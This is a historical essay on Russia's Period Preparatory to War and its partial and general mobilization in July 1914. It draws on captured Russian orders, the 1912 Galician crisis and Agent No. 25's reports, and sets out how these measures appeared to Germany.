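# Russia's Period Preparatory to War and Partial Mobilization in July 1914 as Ambiguous Signals

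## Mobilization in 1914 and the crisis over Serbia

The Period Preparatory to War was a legal state in the Russian Empire in which the army could ready itself for war before any order to mobilize. Russia put it into force on 26 July 1914, during the diplomatic crisis that ended in the First World War. It next tried to mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone, and on 30 July it ordered its whole army to mobilize. Germany declared war on Russia two days later. Russian leaders presented their early steps as precautions that left peace possible. German generals, who soon learned of them, saw their own war plan losing its chances from day to day. Historians still disagree about how much the Russian measures did to bring on the war. (Dates here are in the Western calendar. Russia's own ran thirteen days behind.)

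In 1914 Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary and, less firmly, with Italy. France was allied with Russia, and Britain leaned towards them but had not promised to fight. On 28 June a Bosnian Serb, Gavrilo Princip, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. On 5 July Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary in whatever it did to Serbia, even if that meant war with Russia, which saw itself as the protector of the Slavs. Ministers in Vienna then drew up demands that they expected Serbia to refuse. They held the demands back until the French president was leaving St Petersburg after a state visit, according to *July Crisis 1914*, an article in 1914-1918-online, a scholarly encyclopedia of the war. The Austro-Hungarian envoy delivered the ultimatum in Belgrade at 6 p.m. on 23 July and gave Serbia 48 hours to answer.

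### How a conscript army went to war

The large continental armies were conscript armies, and they were incomplete in peacetime. Young men served for a few years, then went home and stayed on the lists as reservists. A regiment in barracks had its officers, weapons and current conscripts, but it needed reservists to reach war strength and horses to pull its guns and wagons. According to the French military reports behind Luntinen (1984), *French Information on the Russian War Plans 1880-1914*, a single company in Russian Poland might have to absorb up to 80 Polish reservists. The highest formations did not exist in peacetime. Russia ran its troops through territorial commands called military districts. On mobilization, the district staffs became the staffs of field armies, each with three to five corps.

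Mobilization filled these gaps. Reservists reported to collection points and then travelled to their units. Russian infantry and artillery units were to be ready between the third and the ninth day, and reserve troops between the ninth and the fifteenth, with a few as late as the twenty-eighth. Planners counted the days from a "first day of mobilization", which could fall some time after the order. Austria-Hungary's forces against Russia could not begin mobilizing before 4 August, according to *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy.

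The next stage was concentration, in which trains carried the completed units to assembly areas near the frontier. The time this took depended largely on railway capacity. A Russian army corps, with about 25,600 riflemen, 3,000 cavalry and their guns, filled between 128 and 142 trains. A double-track line carried 32 trains a day, so one corps occupied it for four days or slightly more. A single-track line carried only 8 to 16 a day, so the same corps needed between eight and nearly eighteen days. Several corps had to share each line. The journey alone took three to five days from Moscow to Brest, on the western edge of the empire, and eight from Kazan to Warsaw. French observers cited by Luntinen expected the whole Russian concentration to last three to four weeks.

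The mobilization plans of 1914 followed a Prussian model. According to HistoryNet, Prussia moved nearly half a million men to their concentration areas against France in eleven days in 1870. It used nine railway lines, kept to strict timetables and cut back civilian traffic. By 1914, every general staff in Europe had written timetables of its own.

In principle, a government could stop before attacking. Its army could mobilize without concentrating, or concentrate and then wait. Whether the army could wait safely depended on its war plan, and the German and Russian plans differed in this respect.

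### Germany's plan and Russia's slowness

In 1906 German intelligence thought Russia would need thirty days to mobilize, according to 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* (2014). The Russian General Staff estimated sixteen to eighteen days in 1911 and thirteen to fifteen in 1913. Germany could mobilize against Russia in twelve days and Austria-Hungary in sixteen. On paper, Russia had almost caught up with Germany and slightly overtaken Austria-Hungary by 1913.

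Those figures overstate Russia's speed. Troops from the Caucasus and Turkestan needed forty days to reach the front, and if the French estimate for the concentration was even roughly right, thirteen to fifteen days cannot have been enough to bring the entire army to the frontier. The railways were the main reason for the slowness. According to the 1914-1918-online article on the Russian railways, Germany and Austria-Hungary had thirty-two lines running to the Russian border, fourteen of them double-track, while Russia had thirteen, eight of them double-track.

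Even so, Russia's mobilization was getting faster. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, attributes part of the gain to a 1910 reorganization, when Russia adopted a territorial system of mobilization that brought its units to war strength sooner. The reform also moved troops east, away from the tip of Russian Poland, so that they reached full strength more quickly but had further to travel. Berlin and Vienna paid more attention to the speed than to the distance. In December 1913 Russia and France agreed on new railways that by 1917–18 would carry mobilized divisions to the frontier up to 30 per cent faster.

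All of this threatened Germany's only plan for fighting France and Russia together. The Schlieffen plan, named after a former chief of the General Staff, sent most of the German army west through Belgium to defeat France first and left only a small force in the east. When Russia invaded East Prussia, initially with about twenty-six divisions, Germany had about fifteen infantry divisions and one cavalry division there to meet the attack. A force of that size could protect the east only while most of the Russian army was still in its depots or on trains, so Germany had to defeat France and bring its corps back before those troops reached the front.

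Germany's war plan required it to be ready some time before Russia was. Each day of Russian preparation that Germany did not match shortened that lead, whether Russia meant to attack or only to protect itself. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) points out that if Germany had let Russia prepare, it would have had to divide its army between east and west, and a decisive campaign against France would have become impossible.

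Under their military convention of 1892, France and Russia would both begin concentrating their forces as soon as the countries of the Triple Alliance (Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy) mobilized. France was to provide 1.3 million men and Russia 700,000 to 800,000. The French generals who negotiated the convention knew that the Russians would be slow, but they reasoned that Germany would have to keep part of its army in the east if it saw from the start that Russia was going to march.

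By 1914 the Russian plan had become more ambitious. Mobilization Schedule 19 had two variants, both of which included an invasion of East Prussia. Variant A, to be used if Germany attacked France first, sent four armies against Austria-Hungary and two against Germany. Variant G, to be used if Germany's main attack was on Russia, moved one of the four armies to the German front. Russian planners thought a main German attack on Russia was the less likely case.

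### When mobilization meant war

German mobilization led directly to fighting. Germany's war plan depended on a head start, which the army would have lost if it had mobilized and then waited on the French and Belgian borders. Germany ordered mobilization on 1 August, entered Luxembourg on 2 August and invaded Belgium on 4 August.

Russia could bring its army up to war strength and keep it on Russian soil while the diplomats kept talking. Unlike Germany, it did not have to win a campaign in the west before a second enemy was ready, and much of its army assembled far from the border. Russian leaders relied on this difference in July when they insisted that their measures did not make war unavoidable.

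The claim accurately described what the army could do, but it is a weaker guide to what the planners intended. Schedule 19 called for offensives against both Germany and Austria-Hungary to begin before general mobilization was complete. The alliance talks of 1891 had gone further. By Luntinen's account, the French and Russian negotiators agreed to answer any aggression by the Triple Alliance with immediate mobilization and to start the war on the first day of mobilization. Russia could have waited behind its frontier, but its generals had not planned to wait for long, and a long wait would have left France to face most of the German army alone.

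### The people and the dates

Emperor Nicholas II made the final decisions in Russia. His foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, concluded on reading the ultimatum that war was unavoidable. In a statement reprinted in *The July Crisis*, Sazonov (1914) later explained that Serbia could not in practice have carried out some of the demands and that others offended the dignity of an independent state. The views of the war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, are harder to determine. According to Jervis and colleagues, he took a hard line in official meetings but made sure, through informal channels, that Sazonov knew how weak Russia was.

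General Sergei Dobrorolsky ran the mobilization section of the General Staff under its chief, General Nikolai Yanushkevich. Dobrorolsky's memoir, published in Belgrade in 1921, is one of the most quoted sources on these days, but it needs to be read with some care. In the best-known passage, as it appears in English, Dobrorolsky writes that after the first Russian decisions, on 24–25 July, war was "already a decided thing", which sounds like a confession that the government had chosen war. Tarasov (2023), in *Мобилизация как провокация?* ("Mobilization as Provocation?"), traces that wording to the French and German translations. The Russian original is impersonal and fatalistic, closer to "the war was already predetermined", and in context could even mean that Germany had settled the matter. Tarasov also suspects that Dobrorolsky wrote with hindsight, wanting to appear as the one officer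 who had understood from the beginning that Russia could not avoid war with Germany.

The German emperor was Wilhelm II, a cousin of Nicholas. Wilhelm had promised Austria-Hungary support on 5 July, but after seeing Serbia's reply he thought there was no longer any reason for war. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, led the civilian government. He accepted the risk of a European war and calculated that if Russia or France was unwilling to fight, Germany could still use the crisis to break their partnership with Britain. Gottlieb von Jagow ran the Foreign Office. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff, was responsible for the war plan, and Erich von Falkenhayn was Prussian minister of war. Sazonov gave Russia's explanations of what its army was doing to Count Friedrich von Pourtalès, the German ambassador in St Petersburg.

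The table covers events from the ultimatum to Germany's declaration of war on Russia. Its entries for the first Austro-Hungarian mobilization and the Serbian mobilization follow The National Archives in London.

| Date (1914) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July, 6 p.m. | Austria-Hungary delivers its 48-hour ultimatum to Serbia. |
| 24 July | The Russian Council of Ministers advises Serbia not to resist an invasion and decides to seek permission to mobilize. |
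| 25 July | Nicholas II and the ministers approve preparatory military measures. |
| 25 July | Serbia accepts most of the demands, and Austria-Hungary breaks off relations. |
| 25 July | Austria-Hungary orders mobilization against Serbia. |
| 26 July, early hours | Russia puts the Period Preparatory to War into force. |
| By 27 July | Serbia mobilizes. |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. |
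| 29 July | The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, warns Germany that Britain would probably enter a continental war. |
| 29 July, evening | Nicholas II cancels an order for general mobilization and orders partial mobilization instead. |
| 30 July, 3 a.m. | Bethmann Hollweg presses Austria-Hungary to accept a negotiated settlement. |
| 30 July, afternoon | Nicholas II orders general mobilization. |
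| 31 July | Austria-Hungary orders general mobilization. |
| 31 July | Germany proclaims the state of imminent danger of war, its own stage before mobilization, and demands that Russia demobilize. |
| 1 August | France orders general mobilization. |
| 1 August | Germany orders general mobilization. |
| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia. |

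## What Russia learned from the crisis of 1912

Less than two years before July 1914, Russia had waited out an earlier Austro-Hungarian mobilization. In October 1912 Serbia, Bulgaria, Greece and Montenegro went to war with the Ottoman Empire, and Serbian troops pushed towards the Adriatic. Austria-Hungary, which did not want Serbia to have a port there, strengthened its forces near Serbia and also in Galicia, its province on the Russian border. Russia prepared to mobilize in reply but held back, and the crisis passed without a war between the great powers. The Russian General Staff spent the following months studying what it had observed.

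### The hidden build-up in Galicia

Some of the staff's best information came from a spy it called Agent No. 25. Historians usually identify this agent as Colonel Alfred Redl, a former head of Austro-Hungarian counterintelligence. Menning (2019), in *The Legacy of Agent No. 25*, considers this identification reasonably probable but unproven. For years the agent had sent photographs of secret documents, including plans for deployment against Russia, Serbia and Italy. In late 1912 the agent also began to send current news, and Menning prints five of these messages in translation.

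Together they show how an army can grow without announcing a mobilization. At the end of October the agent reported that battalions sent to Bosnia-Herzegovina were to reach their war strength of at least 800 men by drawing soldiers from their parent regiments, without calling up reservists. A letter of 17 November described the next steps. Local offices were to prepare call-up notices that could reach three classes of reservists within 24 hours. Each field artillery regiment was to form a fifth battery, and garrison telegraph stations were to stay open day and night.

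In the last week of November the agent telegraphed that the three corps stationed in Galicia (I, X and XI) were mobilizing, and that two more, in southern Hungary and Croatia, had secret orders to do the same. The agent counted seven corps coming up to war strength, though none had mobilized its rear services. In early December the agent reported daily supply trains to Galicia and 89 guns on their way from the Vienna arsenal to the Galician fortifications.

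Other agents reported that corps in the interior of Austria-Hungary also seemed to be mobilizing without their support units. This puzzled Russian officers until they saw that these corps were sending single battalions and cavalry squadrons to Galicia, which raised the three corps there to the strength of five. Menning estimates that the covert reinforcement totaled 75,000 to 85,000 men.

Austrian newspapers faced severe penalties for mentioning military measures, according to a correspondent's report in the *New York Times* from 25 November 1912, reprinted on a blog as *Alarmed By Russian Activity* (2012). The authorities had seized one edition of the *Arbeiter Zeitung*, and the next appeared with blank spaces. The correspondent also wrote that Vienna was receiving reports of a Russian troop concentration. By then, each side saw the other's precautions as a threat.

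### A race for the railway

The eighty thousand men were too few to decide a European war, but they faced a weak stretch of the Russian frontier. The reorganization of 1910 had moved five and a half corps from the western border into the interior. One cavalry division and two under-strength rifle brigades covered the long gap between Częstochowa and Lublin. East of them, two under-strength corps guarded the railway from Lublin through Kholm to Kovel, and two more held the country around Rovno and Proskurov, in the Kiev district.

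Russia's war plan depended on the Lublin–Kovel railway. Under variant A of Mobilization Schedule 19, which was new that year, troops from the distant Moscow and Kazan districts would join the two corps on the line, and the combined force would become the Fourth and Fifth Armies. They were to cut through Galicia from west to east while the Third Army advanced from the Kiev district to meet them. (The plan gained its fourth southern army in September 1913, when planners carved the Eighth Army out of the Third.)

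In December 1912 Austria-Hungary's further reinforcements could have reached Galicia one to two weeks before the Russian reinforcements could have reached the railway. Austria-Hungary could therefore have attacked and taken the area where the two Russian armies were to assemble before those armies had formed. General Nikolai Kliuev, chief of staff of the Warsaw military district, concluded that Russia could not count on assembling them there as long as the Austrian army stood on the frontier.

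The alternative was to assemble further back. In the Kiev district the troops would retire to the River Sluch, and in the Warsaw district to the Western Bug and the fortress of Brest-Litovsk. This would have given up ten Polish provinces and let the enemy move first. It would also have exposed any Russian force entering East Prussia to attack from behind, so Russia could not have helped France by attacking Germany on the sixteenth day of mobilization.

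### The mobilization that Nicholas II cancelled

Russia first responded by keeping trained men in uniform. In the first half of November, Nicholas II held back the senior class of conscripts, who had finished their service and would normally have gone home. This gave each of the four corps opposite Galicia about 10,000 extra men without Russia calling up any reservists. The four corps were still much weaker than the five full corps facing them.

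By 22 November Russia had also prepared the telegrams for a partial mobilization. Mental Floss' *World War I Centennial*, a popular history, names the districts as Kiev, Warsaw and Odessa. If that list is right, the order would have been poorly suited to the danger. The Warsaw district bordered Germany as well as Austria-Hungary, so Germany could hardly have ignored its mobilization. The order would also have left out the Moscow and Kazan districts, which had the troops that the Fourth and Fifth Armies most needed.

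Nicholas consulted his senior ministers before the telegrams went out. Vladimir Kokovtsov, the prime minister, opposed the plan, and Nicholas reluctantly cancelled it. The historian Sean McMeekin, whom Tarasov quotes, attributes to Kokovtsov the technical argument that Russia could not mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone without using Poland and the Warsaw railway junction. This argument is hard to reconcile with an order that included the Warsaw district. Kokovtsov's political argument is easier to follow. He thought the military measures could well lead to a war for which Russia was unprepared.

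The best-known account of these disputes is Kokovtsov's memoir, published in 1935. In it, Sukhomlinov, the war minister, answers Kokovtsov's objections by saying that war was unavoidable and that Russia would benefit from starting it soon. He adds that Nicholas shared this faith in the army. At a meeting of the Council of Ministers the next day, Sukhomlinov praised the army's splendid condition, and most of the ministers seemed to agree.

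Kokovtsov wrote his account long after the events, and it presents him as prudent and his colleagues as reckless. The historian Dominic Lieven warns against accepting it uncritically, though he does not say that Kokovtsov misreported Sukhomlinov's argument. Marc Trachtenberg, whose essay opens the debate in Jervis and colleagues, doubts that Sukhomlinov believed that argument, because his official and private views also differed in July 1914. On that reading, Sukhomlinov argued as he did because his colleagues expected a war minister to sound confident. That pressure would still have been real, and by July 1914 Kokovtsov was no longer there to resist it, because Nicholas had dismissed him early that year.

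### Why waiting worked

Menning credits Agent No. 25 with influencing the outcome of the crisis, but the dates on the documents suggest that this influence came mostly after the cancelled mobilization. Only the October letter had reached the General Staff by 22 November. The telegram about the Galician corps arrived on 26 November and the letter of 17 November on 28 November. The contents of that letter went into a report to Nicholas two days later. The agent's news therefore mattered more to whether Russia could go on waiting than to the decision of 22–23 November.

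The agent's letter of 17 November was reassuring as well as alarming. It described a warlike mood in Vienna but also an indecisive government. It said that nobody could get a decision out of the Foreign Ministry and that the chief of the General Staff, Blasius Schemua, was passive and without influence. The Russian military attaché in Vienna, Colonel Mikhail Zankevich, independently reported the same division. The agent's last letter gave 15 December as the date by which Austria-Hungary would complete its preparations, followed by the word "Ultimatum". Menning takes this to mean an ultimatum to Serbia.

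When 15 December passed quietly, the Russians concluded that war was not imminent. This was a fairly weak inference, since an ultimatum could have come a week late, but Nicholas did not rely on it entirely. On 24 December he moved some cavalry forward in the two frontier districts and kept the senior class in service beyond the New Year. If Austria-Hungary attacked after all, the armies would assemble on the lines further back, and Russia would lose territory but still have an army.

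Waiting also depended on what other governments did. Diplomats in London had a real chance of settling the dispute. Germany did not push to escalate the crisis either, although the evidence about its role is mixed. Agent No. 25 reported that Germany would send six corps against Russia if war came. *The Memoirs of Raymond Poincaré* quotes the Romanian politician Take Ionescu, who wrote that Austrian generals were angry with Germany for holding them back from attacking Russia in late 1912. This testimony is second-hand, but it does not contradict the agent's report, because Germany could promise help in a war and still prefer to avoid one.

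Some Russian planners saw another use for delay. A Russian document of November 1912, which the Germans captured during the war, recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" that would "lull to sleep as much as possible the enemy's fears". Trachtenberg links this to the aim of taking military preparations as far as possible before Germany reacted. Nothing in the record of December 1912 suggests that Nicholas was waiting for that reason. But a foreign government that saw Russia negotiating while it kept its conscripts in uniform would have had trouble telling the two motives apart.

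### How the experience became a set of warning indicators

The tension lasted until early March 1913. The General Staff then reviewed its sources and the new material that Agent No. 25 had sent in the first months of the year. Menning finds three conclusions in this review, which shaped how Russian officers would judge the next Austro-Hungarian mobilization.

The Russians decided that the Austro-Hungarian system was more flexible than its formal plans implied. Austria-Hungary had separate plans for war against Russia, Serbia and Italy, but it could vary the forces within each and build up against Russia unexpectedly fast, so an announced mobilization against Serbia did not prove that Russia was safe.

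Russian officers also expected the three Galician corps to mobilize secretly, either before a pre-mobilization "alarm" was announced or as soon as it was. They had seen this happen in 1912, and a secret Austro-Hungarian mobilization manual in Russian hands, probably also supplied by Agent No. 25, confirmed it. From then on, they would add three corps to whatever partial mobilization Vienna declared.

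The remaining conclusion was that if Austria-Hungary mobilized more than seven corps, it was probably preparing for something larger than a war with Serbia. Material from the agent indicated that Austria-Hungary would need at most seven corps to defeat Serbia, even if Montenegro fought on Serbia's side. Russia had estimated three corps in 1911, and its formal estimate in March 1914 was six.

Together, these ideas let officers replace a vague worry with a calculation. They could count the corps that Vienna had announced, add three for Galicia and compare the total with six or seven. The staff did exactly this in July 1914.

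The method was sensible, but the 1912 evidence already showed its weaknesses. It assumed that the three Galician corps were mobilizing, so it counted them even without reports. If Austria-Hungary had mobilized five corps against Serbia and none in Galicia, the total would still have been eight. The method could also miss a real danger. Agent No. 25's list of late November 1912 contained seven corps, three of them in Galicia, which did not exceed the threshold. Yet this build-up threatened the assembly area of two Russian armies. The count missed the danger partly because the reinforcements had arrived as loose battalions from corps that were not on the list.

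### What Russia did not repair

Russia adopted one new procedure after the crisis, the regulation of March 1913 that created the Period Preparatory to War. Menning treats it as a direct consequence of late 1912, but according to 1914-1918-online, a commission had finished a draft by early May 1912, several months before the Balkan war began. The crisis may therefore have made the regulation more urgent but cannot have been its origin.

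Russia's position on the frontier changed little after the crisis. The revised war plan of September 1913 did not fundamentally change where troops were stationed in peacetime or the mobilization schedule. The army's large expansion programme was not finally approved until 7 July 1914, nine days after the murders in Sarajevo, and would have taken four years to complete. Russia was still short of armaments and strategic railways. If Austria-Hungary built up its forces early in Galicia again, the Fourth and Fifth Armies would face the same race for the railheads, so Russian officers had good reason to want an earlier start.

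Another gap, which Menning lists first, was that Russia had no workable way to mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone. The army never had to test the order of November 1912 because Russia waited, and no formal plan replaced the order. A Russian government that wanted to threaten Vienna without threatening Berlin would have to improvise a plan during a crisis.

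## The Period Preparatory to War: its rules and what was done under them

Russia had no plan for mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone, but by 1914 it had detailed rules for the days before a mobilization. General Aleksandr Lukomsky, then head of the General Staff's mobilization section, led the interministerial commission that drew them up. The regulation's preamble, as 1914-1918-online quotes it, begins by observing that a period of diplomatic tension always precedes the fighting. The regulation assigned each ministry tasks for this period, so that mobilization and the concentration of troops would run smoothly if the emperor ordered them.

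The German army captured several copies of the regulation during the war. *Rußlands Mobilmachung für den Weltkrieg* (1919) ("Russia's Mobilization for the World War"), a collection of German General Staff material, prints them in translation. They are extracts that Russian staffs made for the Warsaw military district, the border guard and XV Corps, and gaps in the numbering show that they omit some measures. The collection's commentary argues Germany's case, but the Russian orders it prints are more useful, partly because some of them count against that case.

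### How ministers could declare the period

Nicholas II approved the regulation on 2 March 1913. (1914-1918-online gives 15 March, but the captured copies carry the date in both calendars, 17 February and 2 March, so the encyclopedia has probably converted it twice.)

Russia had never before had a fixed procedure for deciding that war might be near. According to 1914-1918-online, the ministers of war, the navy and foreign affairs first had to agree that war was inevitable. An extraordinary meeting of the Council of Ministers then examined their decision and sent it to the emperor for confirmation. The captured copies don't mention inevitability and have the Council fix the start of the period according to the course of the diplomatic negotiations. If the encyclopedia is right, a government that declared the period had already given up on peace, but under the wording of the captured copies,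 ministers only had to think that the talks were going badly.

The planners expected trouble on four frontiers and estimated the cost for each. The western frontier would need about 50 million roubles, the Far East more than 20 million, Turkestan about 13 million and the Caucasus almost 12 million. The total of roughly 95 million covered spending by five ministries.

In this scheme, the western frontier was a single region with a single budget, although it ran along both Germany and Austria-Hungary. The war and navy ministers decided whether the cheaper measures would apply to the whole empire or only part of it, depending on the likely enemy, and the Council named the regions for the more expensive ones. But none of the four budgets was for a crisis with Austria-Hungary alone.

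### The two lists of measures

The regulation sorted its measures mainly by how the government would pay for them. Ministries covered the first list from their ordinary budgets, while the second required extraordinary credits. The second list also included some measures that ordinary budgets could cover but that the drafters thought undesirable at an early stage, presumably because foreigners would notice them. *Предмобилизационное планирование в Российской империи* ("Pre-mobilization Planning in the Russian Empire"), an unsigned Russian summary, describes the second list as more open and says it was meant for use if relations worsened further. The table gives the main entries in the captured copies.

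| Who acts | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| War Ministry | Runs its workshops at full capacity, starts military censorship, and calls up reservists and militiamen for training on the threatened frontier, within the year's budget | Calls up more of them than the year's budget allows, and builds up stocks in fortresses and assembly areas |
| Military district staffs | Send units their rail timetables in sealed packets, post officers at railway junctions, step up intelligence work, and move frontier troops into covering positions | Post military guards on the railways, and offer soldiers' families free travel away from the frontier |
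| Unit commanders | Recall everyone on leave, stop discharging officers, clothe and arm the men, reshoe the horses, and inspect the wagons | Send demolition parties to railway lines, begin engineering work, and fetch the war maps |
| Navy and civil ministries | Stop issuing passports to men liable for service, strengthen the guard on bridges, move gold away from the frontier, and draft limits on exports of horses and grain | Lay mines at naval ports, clear rolling stock from frontier lines, and hold merchant ships that have a wartime role |

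Much of the first list is routine. After completing the list, a regiment had its men in wartime clothing, its horses newly shod and its officers back from leave, but it was still at roughly its peacetime strength.

The drafters also held certain steps back until mobilization. Units received their transport plans for the concentration but could not open the packets. They collected their war maps but kept them in store, and had to return them if no mobilization order came. Engineers could begin work on defences but could not pull down buildings or cut down woods and gardens. Border guards prepared their posts for war but stayed in them and went on watching the frontier. Commanders could buy the baggage horses they lacked in peacetime, but under the captured lists they could not take horses and carts from the population, which was a normal part of mobilization. The rule about returning the maps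 only makes sense if the drafters thought the period might end without a war.

The entry on reservists left the most room for expansion. Both lists let the War Ministry call up reservists and militiamen (a second line behind the reservists) for "training" on the threatened frontier. Where possible, the staffs were to send the reservists to the corps units they would join in a real mobilization. Under the first list, that year's exercise budget limited the number called up, but this limit was already generous. *Rußlands Mobilmachung für den Weltkrieg* counts 456,000 men called up for training in Russia in 1911 and 890,000 in 1914. The second list removed the budget limit, and the captured copies give no other limit. With enough money and the emperor's consent, the War Ministry could have filled up the frontier corps without calling it mobilization.

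### Secrecy and the protocol of November 1912

The regulation required secrecy at several points. Heads of departments sent their orders by cipher telegram. Frontier cavalry and infantry were to take up, "under the guise of manoeuvres", the positions from which they would protect the mobilization. Manoeuvres were a plausible cover in July, when much of the army was in summer camps.

The staff document about lulling an enemy's fears, which Trachtenberg connects with this kind of secrecy, is the protocol of a conference on supply services behind the south-western front under variant A, the plan aimed mainly at Austria-Hungary. Four generals signed it, including Mikhail Alekseev, who had been among the sharpest critics of Russia's earlier, defensive plan. It is dated 8 November 1912, before the regulation. If that date is Old Style, as is likely for an internal Russian paper, the generals signed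 it on 21 November, just as Russia was preparing its telegrams for the partial mobilization that Nicholas then cancelled.

At the time, announcing mobilization also counted as announcing war. The generals wanted to abolish this rule because it could cause serious misunderstandings with powers that Russia did not mean to fight, or did not mean to fight at once. Their second reason was that it could be useful to complete the concentration of troops without opening hostilities, so that the enemy kept some hope of avoiding war. They wanted Russia to cover its measures meanwhile with "skilful diplomatic negotiations". The German translation has *Scheinverhandlungen* (sham negotiations), but a footnote in the same collection gives the Russian phrase, whose adjective means "skilful".

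The generals hoped to gain "a few days" in this way. Even a short delay was valuable because each day without fighting allowed Russia to bring more troops to the front. The generals expected Austria-Hungary to be able to attack on the fifteenth or sixteenth day of its mobilization, while the opening phase of Russia's campaign would last until the thirty-fifth to thirty-seventh day.

The protocol is weak evidence for why Russia acted as it did in July 1914, although the German editors use it that way. It deals with the time after Russia has announced a mobilization, whereas the regulation covers the time before. The generals also urged the government not to lose a minute in proclaiming mobilization, so that Russia would not fall behind Austria-Hungary, which is the opposite of concealing it. The protocol came from a conference on supplies, and nothing in the collection shows that Sazonov or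 Nicholas followed its advice two years later.

Still, the protocol shows that some senior officers thought negotiating in a crisis could have military value even if it settled nothing. An opponent who knew this had some reason to distrust Russian assurances given during military preparations. In his introduction to the debate on 1914, Jervis summarizes Trachtenberg's view that the Russians were duplicitous about their measures and that this shows they knew the risks they were running. Secrecy can also have a more innocent purpose, since quiet precautions are less likely to alarm a neighbour or start a panic at home. The orders of July 1914 are compatible with either motive.

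### The decisions of 24 and 25 July

The Council of Ministers met on 24 July, the day after the ultimatum. Its journal, available in English in the World War I Document Archive's *Russian Memorandum of Advice to Serbia* (1914), records five decisions.

Two of them were diplomatic. Sazonov was to ask the other great powers to persuade Austria-Hungary to extend its deadline, to give them time to study the evidence about the murders in Sarajevo. Russia would also advise Serbia, if it could not defend itself alone, to let the invaders in and entrust its fate to the great powers.

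The decision on mobilization was conditional. The Council authorized the war and navy ministers to ask Nicholas for his consent to mobilize the Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan districts "according to the progress of events". The draft also included the Black Sea fleet. Nicholas added "Baltic" by hand and changed "fleet" to "fleets". Austria-Hungary had no Baltic coast, so this change brought in a force that faced Germany, though Nicholas may have been thinking only of the capital's safety.

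The remaining decisions took effect at once. The war minister was to start stockpiling war material, and the finance minister was to reduce his ministry's funds in Germany and Austria. The ministers therefore already treated Germany as a possible enemy, even though none of the four districts on their list bordered Germany. The journal does not mention the Period Preparatory to War.

The next day, Nicholas and the ministers approved preparatory measures. Word of the meeting got out within hours. *Bayerische Dokumente zum Kriegsausbruch und zum Versailler Schuldspruch* (Dirr, 1925), a collection of Bavarian diplomatic papers, prints a telegram that the Bavarian envoy Grunelius sent from St Petersburg at 2.30 a.m. on 26 July. Grunelius had heard from a source he thought reliable that the Council had decided to go to war as soon as Austria attacked Serbia. He added that the army had cancelled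 all manoeuvres and ordered troops back to their garrisons, and that mobilization had begun in Kiev and apparently also in Moscow and Warsaw.

The news about the manoeuvres and garrisons was right, but the report of mobilization was wrong, since Nicholas did not order mobilization until 29 July. The claim about war is harder to judge because it is hearsay about a closed meeting. A decision to mobilize if Austria-Hungary attacked could easily have become a decision for war as people repeated it.

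Russian ministers took these decisions before the General Staff had finished estimating the scale of Austria-Hungary's mobilization. Its estimate of six full corps and parts of two others, which Menning found in the Russian archives, dates from 27 July, a day after the government declared the Period Preparatory to War. Officers had learned from the events of 1912 to count corps, but the government was responding mainly to the ultimatum and to the break between Austria-Hungary and Serbia.

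### The orders of 26 July

The clearest evidence of what followed is an urgent secret order of 26 July from General Martos, commander of XV Corps in Warsaw, to the commander of the 8th Infantry Division. Martos wrote that the emperor had set that day as the start of the Period Preparatory to War throughout European Russia. The division was to carry out every measure in both lists that fell to troop commanders and military administrators. The corps staff then instructed the division by telephone message to do all this calmly and without unnecessary announcements.

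The order put both lists into effect together from the start, although the second was meant for a worsening crisis. It also covered the districts facing Germany, since European Russia included Warsaw and Vilna, on the German frontier, and St Petersburg, on the Baltic, as well as the four districts that the Council had chosen for a possible mobilization. A cipher telegram and a secret letter from officials in the Baltic province of Livonia, both dated 27 July, confirm that the period had begun there too.

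The mobilization that ministers were considering was supposed to threaten only Austria-Hungary, but the preparations already under way covered the whole western frontier, including the border with Germany. There were practical reasons for this, since the Warsaw district faced both countries and the regulation treated the west as one region. Officers who expected Germany to help Austria-Hungary would also have seen little sense in leaving the German frontier unprepared. But the regulation allowed ministers to limit the area, and Martos's order shows that they did not do so in the west.

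Martos's order told a division to carry out the tasks of troop commanders. Calling up reservists for training was the War Ministry's task and needed a separate decision by the emperor. A division could therefore obey the order in full without receiving any reservists, so the order does not by itself show that any were called up.

### What commanders carried out

Russian papers that the Germans later captured confirm several measures. The army called its troops back from their summer camps, and *Rußlands Mobilmachung für den Weltkrieg* cites a telegram of 25 July to the Warsaw district's chief of staff as proof. Telephone messages to VI Corps show that a Cossack regiment and a dragoon regiment were back in the frontier garrisons of Szczuczyn and Grajewo on 28 July.

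The instructions that went with Martos's order included the recall of men on leave. Observers also saw this happening. On 27 July, Russian officers on holiday at the spa of Ciechocinek received telegrams summoning them to their units.

The covering force's movements on the frontier are also documented. The 6th Hussars and some mounted engineers reached Mława, opposite East Prussia, by midday on 27 July. A battalion of the 3rd Rifle Regiment arrived in Kalisz on 30 July, and a Cossack regiment reached Częstochowa, near German Silesia, the same day. These units, none larger than a regiment, were taking up positions that the first list had provided for. Further north, the governor's office in Kovno, a fortress town on the route to East Prussia, declared a state of war on 26 July.

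The evidence for other measures comes mainly from German observers. They reported infantry guarding the railways near Warsaw and Kovno by 28 July, and on several more lines over the next two days. They also reported mines at the mouth of the Dvina near Riga. By 30 July they had seen the fortresses of Osowiec, Łomża, Pułtusk and Novogeorgievsk taking in weapons and food. These reports are consistent with the second list, which Russia had put into force and which ordered railway guards, mines and fortress stocks.

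Local officials did not always stay within the rules. On 27 and 28 July, border guards left their posts in several places, although the regulation required them to stay. Some had returned by 29 July, and the German editors concluded that the guards had left too hastily and against their superiors' instructions. In a few places officers' families began to leave the frontier until a telegram stopped them. Officials in Łuków and Grodzisk, in Russian Poland, put up mobilization notices on 29 July, a day before Russia ordered general mobilization. The editors suspect that someone there published a confidential order too soon.

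Mistakes like these show how hard it was to run such a system quietly. Thousands of officers and clerks had received secret instructions, but none of them had been through a crisis under the new rules, and some did more than they had been told to. A foreign observer who saw an abandoned border post could not tell whether St Petersburg had ordered the withdrawal.

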